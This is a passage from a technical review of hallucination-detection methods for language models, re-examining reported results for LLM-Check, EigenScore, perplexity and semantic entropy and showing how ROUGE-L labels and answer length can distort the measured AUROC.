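The INSIDE result in the LLM-Check paper does not show how EigenScore performs as designed, because the sampled responses did not come from the model under test. Sriramanan and colleagues generated 20 responses to each prompt with GPT-3 and ran them through Llama-2-7B. The score therefore measures how much GPT-3's responses varied in Llama-2's internal representations, while the label applies to a passage written by ChatGPT or a Llama 2 model. If GPT-3 correctly stated a fact that the other model got wrong, its responses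 could agree with each other, and the score would miss the error in the passage. Even so, INSIDE scored slightly higher than the Hidden Score.

SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which checks an answer against other sampled answers, performed at chance level when Llama-2-7B did the checking. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that it did better in its original tests because similar GPT-3 models both wrote and checked the answers.

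The results for perplexity and entropy appear to contain an error. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B have the same AUROC, accuracy and detection rate, to two decimal places, for perplexity, logit entropy and windowed entropy. Only the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differ. Two models with different vocabularies and training would almost never produce nine matching figures. Someone probably copied one model's results into the other's rows, but the paper does not explain the match, so readers cannot tell which model the figures belong to. The conclusion that perplexity performs close to chance doesn't depend on these figures, because perplexity also scored only 54.0% with Vicuna-7B.

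### Single sentences and news summaries

Sriramanan and colleagues also tested LLM-Check on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, of which 1,392 contained hallucinations. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated against the share of hallucinated sentences caught. Random guessing would score 73.0%, the share of hallucinated sentences in the data. The Attention Score from Llama-2 reached 80.0%, while SelfCheckGPT with Llama-2 reached 72.8%, no better than guessing. When 5% of accurate sentences were wrongly flagged, the Attention Score caught 9.4% of the hallucinated ones. Early layers could be best on this dataset, so the advice to use layers 19 to 23 does not hold for every kind of text.

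The results were weaker on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the parts of model outputs that the supplied documents did not support. Sriramanan and colleagues used its news summaries, again with Llama-2-7B as the reader. The table's counts of hallucinated summaries follow from the published percentages; for example, every detection rate for GPT-4 is a multiple of 1/27. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for groups of these sizes.

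| Model that wrote the summaries | Hallucinated summaries | Perplexity | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Expected best of 32 useless layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 221 | 53.7% | 54.1% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 145 | 52.5% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 101 | 57.0% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 52.1% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 193 | 52.1% | 53.7% | 55.4% | 56.1% |

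The Hidden Score and Attention Score range from about 54% to 64%. They exceed the values in the last column only for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, by about three points at most. The more correlated the layers are, the more those values make for too strict a comparison, but the results are still weak evidence that either score detects unsupported claims in summaries.

Sriramanan and colleagues observe that LLM-Check does better on summaries from larger models. The highest figures are for GPT-4, but they are based on 27 hallucinated and 27 clean summaries, too few to establish a trend. The white-box result, where Llama-2-7B scores its own summaries, is surprising. If a model's internal states reflect its knowledge, detection should work best in this case, yet the AUROC was among the lowest.

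### Inserted errors reverse the order

Mishra and colleagues also produced a large set of artificial errors for training their own detector. ChatGPT rewrote Wikipedia passages in various styles, and then ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted errors into them, about three per passage. The "Ballad of Big Al" example comes from this set. Sriramanan and colleagues tested LLM-Check on 250 pairs of true and altered passages, with reference texts in the prompt:

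| Score | AUROC with Llama-2 | AUROC with Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed entropy | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| Logit entropy | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Perplexity | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Attention Score | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| Hidden Score | 51.4% | Not reported |

Perplexity and entropy were near chance on the annotated passages but beat the Attention Score on the altered ones. At a 5% false positive rate, windowed entropy with Llama-2 detected 85 of the 250 altered passages, compared with 29 for the Attention Score. The Hidden Score reached only 51.4% at its best layer, so no layer gave a useful signal.

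Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that inserting errors changes the probability of the whole text. When a model hallucinates on its own, it generates words to which it assigns fairly high probability. An editor that replaces "Allosaurus" with "Tyrannosaurus" is not limited to likely words, and the true name is in the references, so the model reading the passage may give the false name a low probability. Pairing each passage with its edited version also makes the task easier for perplexity, because the shared topic and style remove much of the variation that would otherwise obscure the effect of an error. A good result on inserted errors therefore does not show that a score can detect the errors a model makes on its own.

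### Results by type of error

The annotated benchmark sorts errors into six types. An entity error is a single wrong detail, such as a name or date, a relation error is a wrong connection between things, and a sentence error is a whole statement that contradicts the evidence. The other three types are invented things, subjective opinions and unverifiable claims. Sriramanan and colleagues give results for every type except sentence errors. The examples are adapted from Mishra and colleagues.

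| Type and example | Passages per group | Perplexity | Logit entropy | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: a wrong birth date | 187 | 60.1% | 45.9% | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| Relation: Messi acquired the club PSG | 25 | 58.1% | 55.8% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Invented: his famous "airplane kick" | 60 | 69.0% | 44.1% | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| Subjective: he is the world's best player | 91 | 48.4% | 61.2% | 56.3% | 67.1% |
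| Unverifiable: he sings for his family | 87 | 49.3% | 60.2% | 63.3% | 67.8% |

Invented things were the easiest to detect, and both the Hidden Score and the Attention Score did far better on them than a lucky choice of layer would explain. The relation results are weak evidence because, with only 25 passages in each group, the best of 32 layers would average about 67% even if none of them could detect hallucinations. The best layer for the Attention Score was 20 or 21 for every type except unverifiable claims, where it was layer 5.

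The Hidden Score reached 67.9% on entity errors, the most common type in the benchmark, but only 58.4% on the mixed set. This gap is hard to interpret, but it may come from the choice of comparison passages. The entity test has 187 passages in each group, more than the 167 clean passages in the main test, so some of its comparison passages may contain errors of other types.

Logit entropy has an AUROC below 50% for entity errors and invented things, which means that passages with those errors tended to have lower entropy than passages without them. Sriramanan and colleagues note that reversing a score's sign helps for some error types, with negative perplexity helping to detect entity errors and positive perplexity helping to detect relation errors. Taken literally, this means that passages with entity errors tended to have lower perplexity than the others, contrary to the hypothesis that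 models give false statements a low probability.

A user who doesn't yet know whether a passage contains an error cannot use the error type to decide whether high or low perplexity should count as evidence of one. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, replacing the single threshold with an interval and flagging passages whose perplexity is unusually low or unusually high.

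## Independent re-tests with labels closer to human judgment

Chen and colleagues labelled answers by comparing them with a short reference, using word overlap, sentence similarity or exact match. If those labels are often wrong, they may account for part of EigenScore's lead over perplexity. *The Illusion of Progress* tests this by evaluating several detectors on the same answers, once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from an LLM judge. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced the answers from memory, in response to Google queries (NQ-Open), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and SQuAD questions.

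### How word overlap mislabels answers

The models often wrote full sentences despite the instruction to answer "as briefly as possible". A correct answer in a full sentence can score too low on ROUGE-L to count as correct, as in the earlier example about the capital of France. With a one-word reference, any answer of more than five words scores below the study's threshold of 0.3, even if it contains the reference.

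Word-overlap scoring can also accept wrong answers. A model answered "23 episodes" to a question about a season of *Grey's Anatomy*, and the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes.

The two kinds of label give very different pictures of how often the models were right:

| Model and dataset | Right according to ROUGE-L | Right according to the judge |
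|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama, SQuAD | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8% | 71.1% |

On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L rejects at least four out of five Mistral answers that the judge accepts.

### Comparing both labels with human judgments

To find out which label to trust, the researchers had three annotators, recruited from their friends and acquaintances, judge 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, and compared both labels with those judgments. In the table, precision is the share of answers labelled wrong that the annotators also considered wrong. Recall is the share of answers the annotators considered wrong that were also labelled wrong.

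| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

Only one set of counts fits these figures. The annotators considered 70 of the 200 answers wrong, and each label marked 67 of those as wrong. ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 answers that the annotators accepted, while the judge rejected 24. With these counts, the agreement column matches Cohen's kappa. ROUGE-L therefore found nearly all the wrong answers but had low precision, whereas the paper's discussion of the table says ROUGE has high precision but misses hallucinations.

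The study is good evidence that the judge's labels are better than ROUGE-L's, but it doesn't show how much better they are on typical answers, because the researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the two disagreed. The annotators also accepted 65% of the sample, whereas the judge accepted only 39% of all Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. ROUGE-L and the judge must have agreed on at least 70 of the 200 sampled answers, although an appendix suggests they disagreed on all of them. ROUGE-L was right on 97 answers and the judge on 173, which adds up to 270, but the total would be 200 if exactly one of them had been right each time.

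### How a bad label can flatter a detector

Suppose a detector gives higher suspicion scores to full sentences than to short answers, and ROUGE-L labels every full sentence wrong and every short answer right:

| Answer | Suspicion score | ROUGE-L label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.9 | Wrong | Right |
| Full sentence | 0.8 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Full sentence | 0.7 | Wrong | Right |
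| Short answer | 0.3 | Right | Right |
| Short answer | 0.2 | Right | Wrong |
| Short answer | 0.1 | Right | Right |

With the ROUGE-L labels, the detector ranks every answer labeled wrong above every answer labeled right, so its AUROC is 1. With the correct labels, there are eight pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and the detector orders four of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

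Label errors unrelated to the detector's score instead move its AUROC toward 0.5, because right answers are randomly labeled wrong and wrong answers are randomly labeled right.

### The results with a judge

The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three datasets. *The Illusion of Progress* calls the Hidden Score LogDet.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
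|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Hidden Score | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore is the best of these five for both models with ROUGE-L labels. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is best for both. Perplexity beats EigenScore for Llama but not for Mistral, and the Hidden Score performs close to chance.

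Perplexity and EigenScore both drop most for Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584 and EigenScore from 0.873 to 0.669. *The Illusion of Progress* reports these as drops of 45.9% and 30.4%, but it divides each difference by the lower figure. Measured from the starting values, the drops are 31.5% and 23.4%. The abstract of the November 2025 conference version still gives 45.9%.

Both percentages are calculated from a baseline of zero, but guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters, and EigenScore's lead shrinks by a little over half.

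The paper concludes that performance drops steeply "across all methods", but some detectors scored higher with the judge's labels. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity's score rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and semantic entropy's from 0.769 to 0.832. Length-normalized entropy scored higher on all three datasets for Llama. Labels based on word overlap can therefore understate a detector's ability as well as overstate it.

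The judge's mistakes would explain only part of the drops if they were unrelated to a detector's score. In the human study, about 26% of the answers the judge called wrong were right, and about 3% of those it called right were wrong. Unrelated errors at these rates would multiply the distance of a detector's AUROC from 0.5 by 1 − 0.26 − 0.03, or 0.71. Correcting for this would raise EigenScore on Mistral's NQ-Open answers from 0.669 to about 0.74, and perplexity from 0.584 to about 0.62. Both would still be far below their ROUGE-L figures, and the correction is probably too large because the study's sample contained so many disputed answers. Judge errors that depend on the type of answer could have other effects. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors with noisy labels of this kind and found that the noise hindered detection.

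None of the 108 AUROC values for this setting, which include those for three measures of answer length, is below 0.5, although twelve are within 0.02 of it. This is odd, because a useless score should fall below 0.5 about half the time. The researchers may have decided case by case whether a high or a low score indicates hallucination, and reported whichever gave the better AUROC. That would make the weakest scores look better than they are, and a user would need labelled answers to make the same choice.

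The paper also reports large drops in the area under the precision-recall curve, but some of those figures can't be right if wrong answers are the class to be detected. With 92% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers labelled wrong, even the worst possible ranking would score about 0.78, yet the paper reports 0.664 for perplexity.

### Shorter answers narrow the gap

The researchers repeated the test with five examples in the prompt, each with a brief answer such as "Paris". This encourages the model to answer in the same form as the reference answers, so word overlap should measure correctness better.

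| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| Hidden Score | 0.659 | 0.648 | 0.679 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.732 |

The choice of label now makes little difference to perplexity or EigenScore for Llama, but it still matters for Mistral, especially for perplexity. The Hidden Score improves from near chance to about 0.65 with the judge's labels, so its poor result without examples doesn't hold for every prompt.

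Refusals complicate the comparison for Llama. It declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included examples, compared with 139 without them. The study counts refusals as hallucinations, so they make up about 27% of the "wrong" answers with examples. A detector could score higher by recognizing refusals without getting any better at recognizing false claims.

These results partly support Chen and colleagues' findings. The sampled answers they published are mostly short phrases, for which word overlap is less misleading. EigenScore also beat perplexity by a wide margin on conversational questions when they scored answers by exact match. But exact match rejects any rewording of the reference, so it shares ROUGE-L's main weakness. Stronger evidence for EigenScore is that it beat guessing on every dataset with the judge's labels, with AUROCs between 0.638 and 0.734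 even without examples in the prompt.

### The Attention Score and probes trained on attention

*The Illusion of Progress* did not include LLM-Check's Attention Score. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They excluded answers that the judge could not classify, including refusals. The score averaged over all layers performed close to chance on most of the datasets.

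Choosing a better layer helped only a little. With a single layer, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 across the six datasets.

The study also trained two probes on attention maps. The first takes the same log-determinants that go into the Attention Score, but keeps a separate value for each head and learns how much weight to give it. The second, LapEigvals, starts with the average attention each token receives from itself and later tokens, and subtracts the token's attention to itself. It keeps the largest of these differences for each head, compresses them and passes them to a logistic regression. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

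| Dataset | Attention Score | Probe on the log-determinants | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| HaluEval | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.829 |

The first probe's results support the earlier suggestion that the Attention Score loses useful information by averaging over heads.

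This comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that the trained detectors it tested were near random on unfamiliar data. Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained several detectors on every dataset except the one used for testing. The detectors' performance dropped substantially, and on average they did worse than an untrained method that combines token probabilities with attention to the previous token.

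*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reported AUROCs between 0.637 and 0.773 for the Attention Score across four models and seven datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score reached 0.678 on TriviaQA and 0.770 on HaluEval, far above the 2025 figures. Every trained probe still outperformed the Attention Score.

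The 2026 paper doesn't explain the improvement. It used a lower sampling temperature, but the 2025 study also tested that temperature and got results near chance. Other differences include the prompt, the judge (GPT-4.1) and the removal of very long answers. It is also unclear whether higher or lower scores indicate hallucination. The 2026 paper describes hallucinated answers as having lower Attention Scores, while LLM-Check flags higher ones. If the paper's AUROCs follow its description, LLM-Check's own rule would have an AUROC between 0.23 and 0.36 on the same answers, which is worse than guessing.

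### Other tasks and newer models

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared perplexity, EigenScore and the Attention Score on question answering, summarization and translation. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Falcon-3-10B. For most questions and all summaries, the labels came from AlignScore, a model that measures how well one text agrees with another. Translations had a separate quality score, and mathematics and multiple-choice questions were marked for accuracy. These labels are less dependent on exact wording than ROUGE-L, but they are not the same as an LLM judge's. Averaged over the four models, the AUROCs were:

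| Score | Questions | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| EigenScore | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Attention Score | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Perplexity leads on all three tasks, and the researchers' own method beat its overall average by only 0.006. One possible reason is that these are base models, which have not had the post-training that often makes a model's probabilities less well calibrated.

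Perplexity also beat EigenScore on questions in a smaller test of two instruction-tuned models, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Scores use the scale described earlier, where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is the best possible. On questions, Perplexity scored 0.388 and 0.419 for the two models respectively, EigenScore 0.305 and 0.348, and the Attention Score 0.111 and 0.089.

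On summaries, by contrast, the Attention Score was the best of 16 methods for both models, at 0.321 and 0.230, compared with 0.162 and 0.139 for perplexity. Because the Attention Score includes the source document's tokens, it may be detecting documents that are hard to summarize rather than errors in the summaries.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.59 on six datasets. Average log-probability, which ranks answers the same way as perplexity, scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

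The EigenScore results are weaker evidence against the method than they appear. Several of the datasets pair a prepared right answer with a prepared wrong answer to the same question. EigenScore gives one score per question, so both answers get the same score, and its AUROC should be about 0.5 no matter how well it detects hallucinations in the model's own answers. On RAGTruth, the human labels apply to responses written by earlier models, so they may not match the variation that EigenScore measures in Llama-3.3's samples.

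The log-probability result is more informative because the calculation uses the labelled answer itself. Log-probability scored only 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.56 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. Two trained probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but a simple text comparison with no access to the model reached 0.77, so some of the probes' success may come from differences in wording. The same probes scored below 0.5 on RAGTruth.

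*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that a basic LLM judge was competitive with popular specialized detectors in tests where the answering model had documents to consult. The judge requires another model call, but not access to the answering model's hidden states or attention maps.

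## How much of the signal is answer length

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a detector that gives long answers higher scores can reach a good AUROC without detecting anything else about the error. Length is then a confounder, related to both the score and correctness.

Suppose a model gives 50 long answers, 35 of them wrong, and 50 short ones, 15 of them wrong. A detector that only checks whether an answer is long has an AUROC of 0.70. If labeling by word overlap mistakenly marks ten of the 15 correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.81, even though the answers and the detector haven't changed.

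*The Illusion of Progress* tested answer length itself as a hallucination detector. On Mistral's answers to Google queries, length had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE-L labels, higher than any other detector in the study. With an LLM judge's labels, its AUROC was 0.634, so most, but not all, of its apparent success came from the ROUGE-L labels.

### Length as a baseline

The study also measured the Pearson correlation between each score and answer length:

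| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Hidden Score | −0.185 | 0.311 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |

A linear fit on answer length accounts for 68% of the variance in EigenScore with Llama and 80% with Mistral. These figures are the squared correlations between length and score.

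EigenScore tends to rise with answer length because exact repeats among the sampled answers lower the score, and long answers rarely repeat exactly. Suppose a model samples one of two wordings at every token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Two sampled answers will be identical 67% of the time if they are two tokens long, but only 2% of the time if they are twenty tokens long, even if every wording means the same thing.

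Perplexity rises with answer length for Llama and falls for Mistral. If wrong answers are longer for both models, length makes a detector that flags high perplexity more accurate on Llama's answers and less accurate on Mistral's.

A high correlation does not prove that a score detects only length. An unsure model might write longer answers and also more varied ones, in which case EigenScore would follow length while still responding to uncertainty. A fairer test is whether the score beats length as a detector. These are average AUROCs with the judge's labels, with and without example answers in the prompt:

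| Score | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, examples | Mistral, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the graded answer | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.680 | 0.645 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the samples' lengths | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.570 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
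| Hidden Score | 0.520 | 0.544 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Without examples, EigenScore beats the average length of the sampled answers by only 0.006 for Llama and 0.011 for Mistral. With examples, it leads by 0.025 for Llama and trails by 0.019 for Mistral. Counting the words in the ten sampled answers therefore works about as well as computing EigenScore from them. The Hidden Score does worse than the length of a single answer in every column. Perplexity clearly beats length for Llama but loses to it for Mistral. Only semantic entropy beats all three length measures throughout.

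When the prompt contains examples, answer length may detect hallucinations partly because the study counts refusals as hallucinations. The examples encourage answers of a word or two, while a refusal usually takes a full sentence.

### The repetition test

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers. This adds words but no new claims. With ROUGE-L labels, the AUROC rose on all three datasets:

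| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The paper doesn't name the detector. It was probably perplexity, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's scores without examples in the prompt. However, the SQuAD value doesn't match perplexity's score of 0.516.

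The labels can account for much of the rise. If the reference is one word long and a correct answer has three words, its ROUGE-L score is 0.5, which passes the study's threshold of 0.3. Repeating the answer once lowers the score to 0.29, so the answer is now labeled wrong. With more repetition, only the shortest answers still pass, and any detector whose scores correlate with length agrees more closely with the labels.

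If the detector was perplexity, the high AUROC of 0.852 also suggests that the researchers treated low perplexity as the sign of hallucination, the reverse of the usual rule. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, and ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, so the answers marked wrong would tend to have low perplexity.

### When the score and the label share a bias

Santilli and colleagues work out how label errors affect AUROC in general. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Measuring AUROC means comparing an answer labelled right with one labelled wrong, and there are three possibilities:

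- Both labels are correct, with probability $ab$. The detector orders the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC implies.
- Both labels are mistaken, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The pair is back to front, so the detector agrees with the labels with probability 1 − AUROC.
- One label is mistaken. The two answers are then both right or both wrong, and the detector agrees with the labels half the time.

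This assumes that the label's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score among answers that are equally right or wrong. Adding up the cases and simplifying gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

For example, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. As long as $a+b$ exceeds 1, such errors cannot reverse the order of the two detectors, except by chance in a small sample.

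The result changes if labeling errors are correlated with the detector's score. The measured AUROC is too high if the correct answers mislabeled as wrong tend to be ones the detector scores as likely hallucinations, as in the earlier example with full sentences. It is too low if they tend to be ones the detector scores as unlikely hallucinations. The size of the error depends on the detector, so the ranking of detectors can change, and a larger sample does not help.

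Suppose 500 answers are long and 500 are short, and 200 in each group are wrong. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC as a detector is 0.5. If the labels wrongly mark half of the 300 correct long answers as incorrect, length's measured AUROC rises to 0.652. With the same labels, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.70 and whose scores are unrelated to length drops to 0.645 and ranks below length.

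Santilli and colleagues looked for a length effect across eight scores, seven kinds of label, four models and four question sets. The scores included perplexity but not EigenScore or LLM-Check. Answer length was competitive with the detectors when the labels came from word overlap or vector similarity, but ranked last when language models judged the answers.

The judges least affected by length were Qwen2.5-72B, which was asked whether the answers matched, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. They also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. ROUGE-L recall came next. Extra words do not lower it, but an answer that lists several guesses can pass if one is right.

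Length was a worse detector here than in *The Illusion of Progress*, although both studies used judges. One likely reason is that Santilli and colleagues prompted models for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for right and wrong answers to differ in length.

Labels from a judge can still share a bias with the detector's score. If the same language model judges the answers and helps compute the score, the same error may affect the label and the score. Word-overlap labels can also share a bias with perplexity that is unrelated to length, because an unusual but correct word can raise perplexity and fail to match the reference.

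### Subtracting the length trend

Perplexity divides by the number of tokens to remove the effect of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that this tends to overcorrect. They tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on translation, summaries and school mathematics, and EuroLLM 9B on translation only. Perplexity fell as outputs got longer in all 24 combinations of model and translation dataset, and the trend was statistically significant in 22. It also fell for Llama and Gemma on summaries and mathematics. Averaging may contribute by diluting the effect of uncertain tokens, and later tokens may also be easier to predict because more text precedes them.

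Quality followed a different pattern. As outputs got longer, translation quality hardly changed, summaries improved slightly, and accuracy in mathematics dropped. Longer mathematics solutions looked safer by perplexity even though they were more often wrong, so length hid errors instead of inflating the detector's performance.

The correction uses a straight line. First, collect a set of outputs and fit a line that predicts the score from the length:

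$$\hat{u} = \alpha \cdot \text{length} + \beta$$

Then subtract the predicted score from the actual score of each new output. What remains shows whether an output is more suspect than is usual for its length. Suppose the fitted line for log-perplexity is 0.50 − 0.01 × length:

| Output | Length | Log-perplexity | Predicted from length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
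| B | 30 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A has the higher raw score, but B is more suspect after the correction.

This version needs no labels, and Vashurin and colleagues use it for translation. For summaries and mathematics, where quality itself varies with length, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length and subtract its prediction too. If the predicted quality is 0.90 − 0.01 × length, it is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. The final scores are −0.78 and −0.48, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.30. Fitting the second line requires examples with known quality, and quality and score must be on comparable scales because the formula subtracts one from the other.

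The gains were modest in most cases. On the same scale that Vazhentsev and colleagues used for discarding doubtful answers, perplexity gained an average of 0.02 to 0.05 in translation, depending on the quality measure, and 0.01 on summaries. In mathematics it gained 0.09, rising from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma. Part of this gain may come from fitting the second line, which in effect trains a small length-based detector on labelled answers. The score most similar to EigenScore in the study, which is based on word overlap between samples, changed by at most 0.03.

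### When length is evidence of error

Removing the effect of length can discard useful information, because an answer with more claims has more chances to include a false one. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims contains an error 23% of the time, and one with twenty claims 64% of the time. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI-written chest X-ray interpretations, found that length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782, and that 97% of the longest fifth of responses contained a hallucination. A length-based warning is accurate for these responses, but it doesn't identify the false claim, and a long response may be no less accurate per claim than a short one.

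In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models, using the number of tokens as a baseline. The table gives average AUROCs for some of these scores. Total log-probability is the sum in the perplexity formula before dividing by length, with the sign reversed so that unlikely answers score higher.

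| Task | Token count | Total log-probability | Perplexity | EigenScore | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers based on a source | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Short factual questions | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Long factual answers | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Questions about things that don't exist | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

On RAGTruth, dividing by length turns a moderately useful score into one that does slightly worse than guessing. The Attention Score detects hallucinations there as well as token count does, but this version of the score differs from LLM-Check's. Agnimo and colleagues add up the values instead of averaging them, and treat low self-attention as a sign of hallucination. Each extra token can then only raise the score, which helps explain its correlation of 0.61 with token count.

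When the RAGTruth answers were sorted by length into five equal groups, the share of hallucinated answers for Llama-2-13B rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Within a group, where lengths are similar, token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. The Attention Score ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the groups for this model, so at some lengths it captured something other than length. That may be the type of task rather than errors in the answer, because the score includes the prompt and RAGTruth mixes three kinds of task.

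Grouping by length is a simple form of length matching, which asks whether a detector can separate right from wrong answers of the same length. A partial correlation asks a similar question without discarding or grouping any answers. If $r_{se}$ is the correlation between score and error, $r_{sl}$ between score and length, and $r_{el}$ between error and length, the correlation between score and error with length held fixed is

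$$\frac{r_{se} - r_{sl}\,r_{el}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sl}^2)(1-r_{el}^2)}}$$

Suppose a score correlates 0.83 with length, about the same as EigenScore for Llama, and error correlates 0.40 with the score and 0.35 with length. Controlling for length, the correlation between the score and error is 0.21, about half the original. If error correlated only 0.29 with the score, the controlled correlation would be almost zero. *The Illusion of Progress* reports no such test for EigenScore, so EigenScore's high correlation with length doesn't show whether it predicts error beyond what length already predicts.

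The calculation can also hold correctness fixed, to show whether a score follows length among answers that are equally right or wrong. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a score based on the model's confidence at the start of an answer. On one question set, correlations with length of −0.13 to −0.16 shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04, so correctness explained most of the link. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 remained for two of the three models. A score that follows length in this way can wrongly flag correct answers because they are long. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) found that its own detector, which finds the least confident stretch of text, raised more false alarms on the longest answers.

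A detector that needs ten samples or access to hidden states should at least outperform answer length, which is easy to measure. In *U-Space* (2026), controlling for length reduced the AUROC of length alone from 68.6% to 52.4%, and several established scores fell as well. Semantic entropy was then only 0.1 percentage points better on average than a simpler entropy score. Controlling for length can be too strict if uncertainty itself makes a model write more, because it then removes part of the effect being measured.

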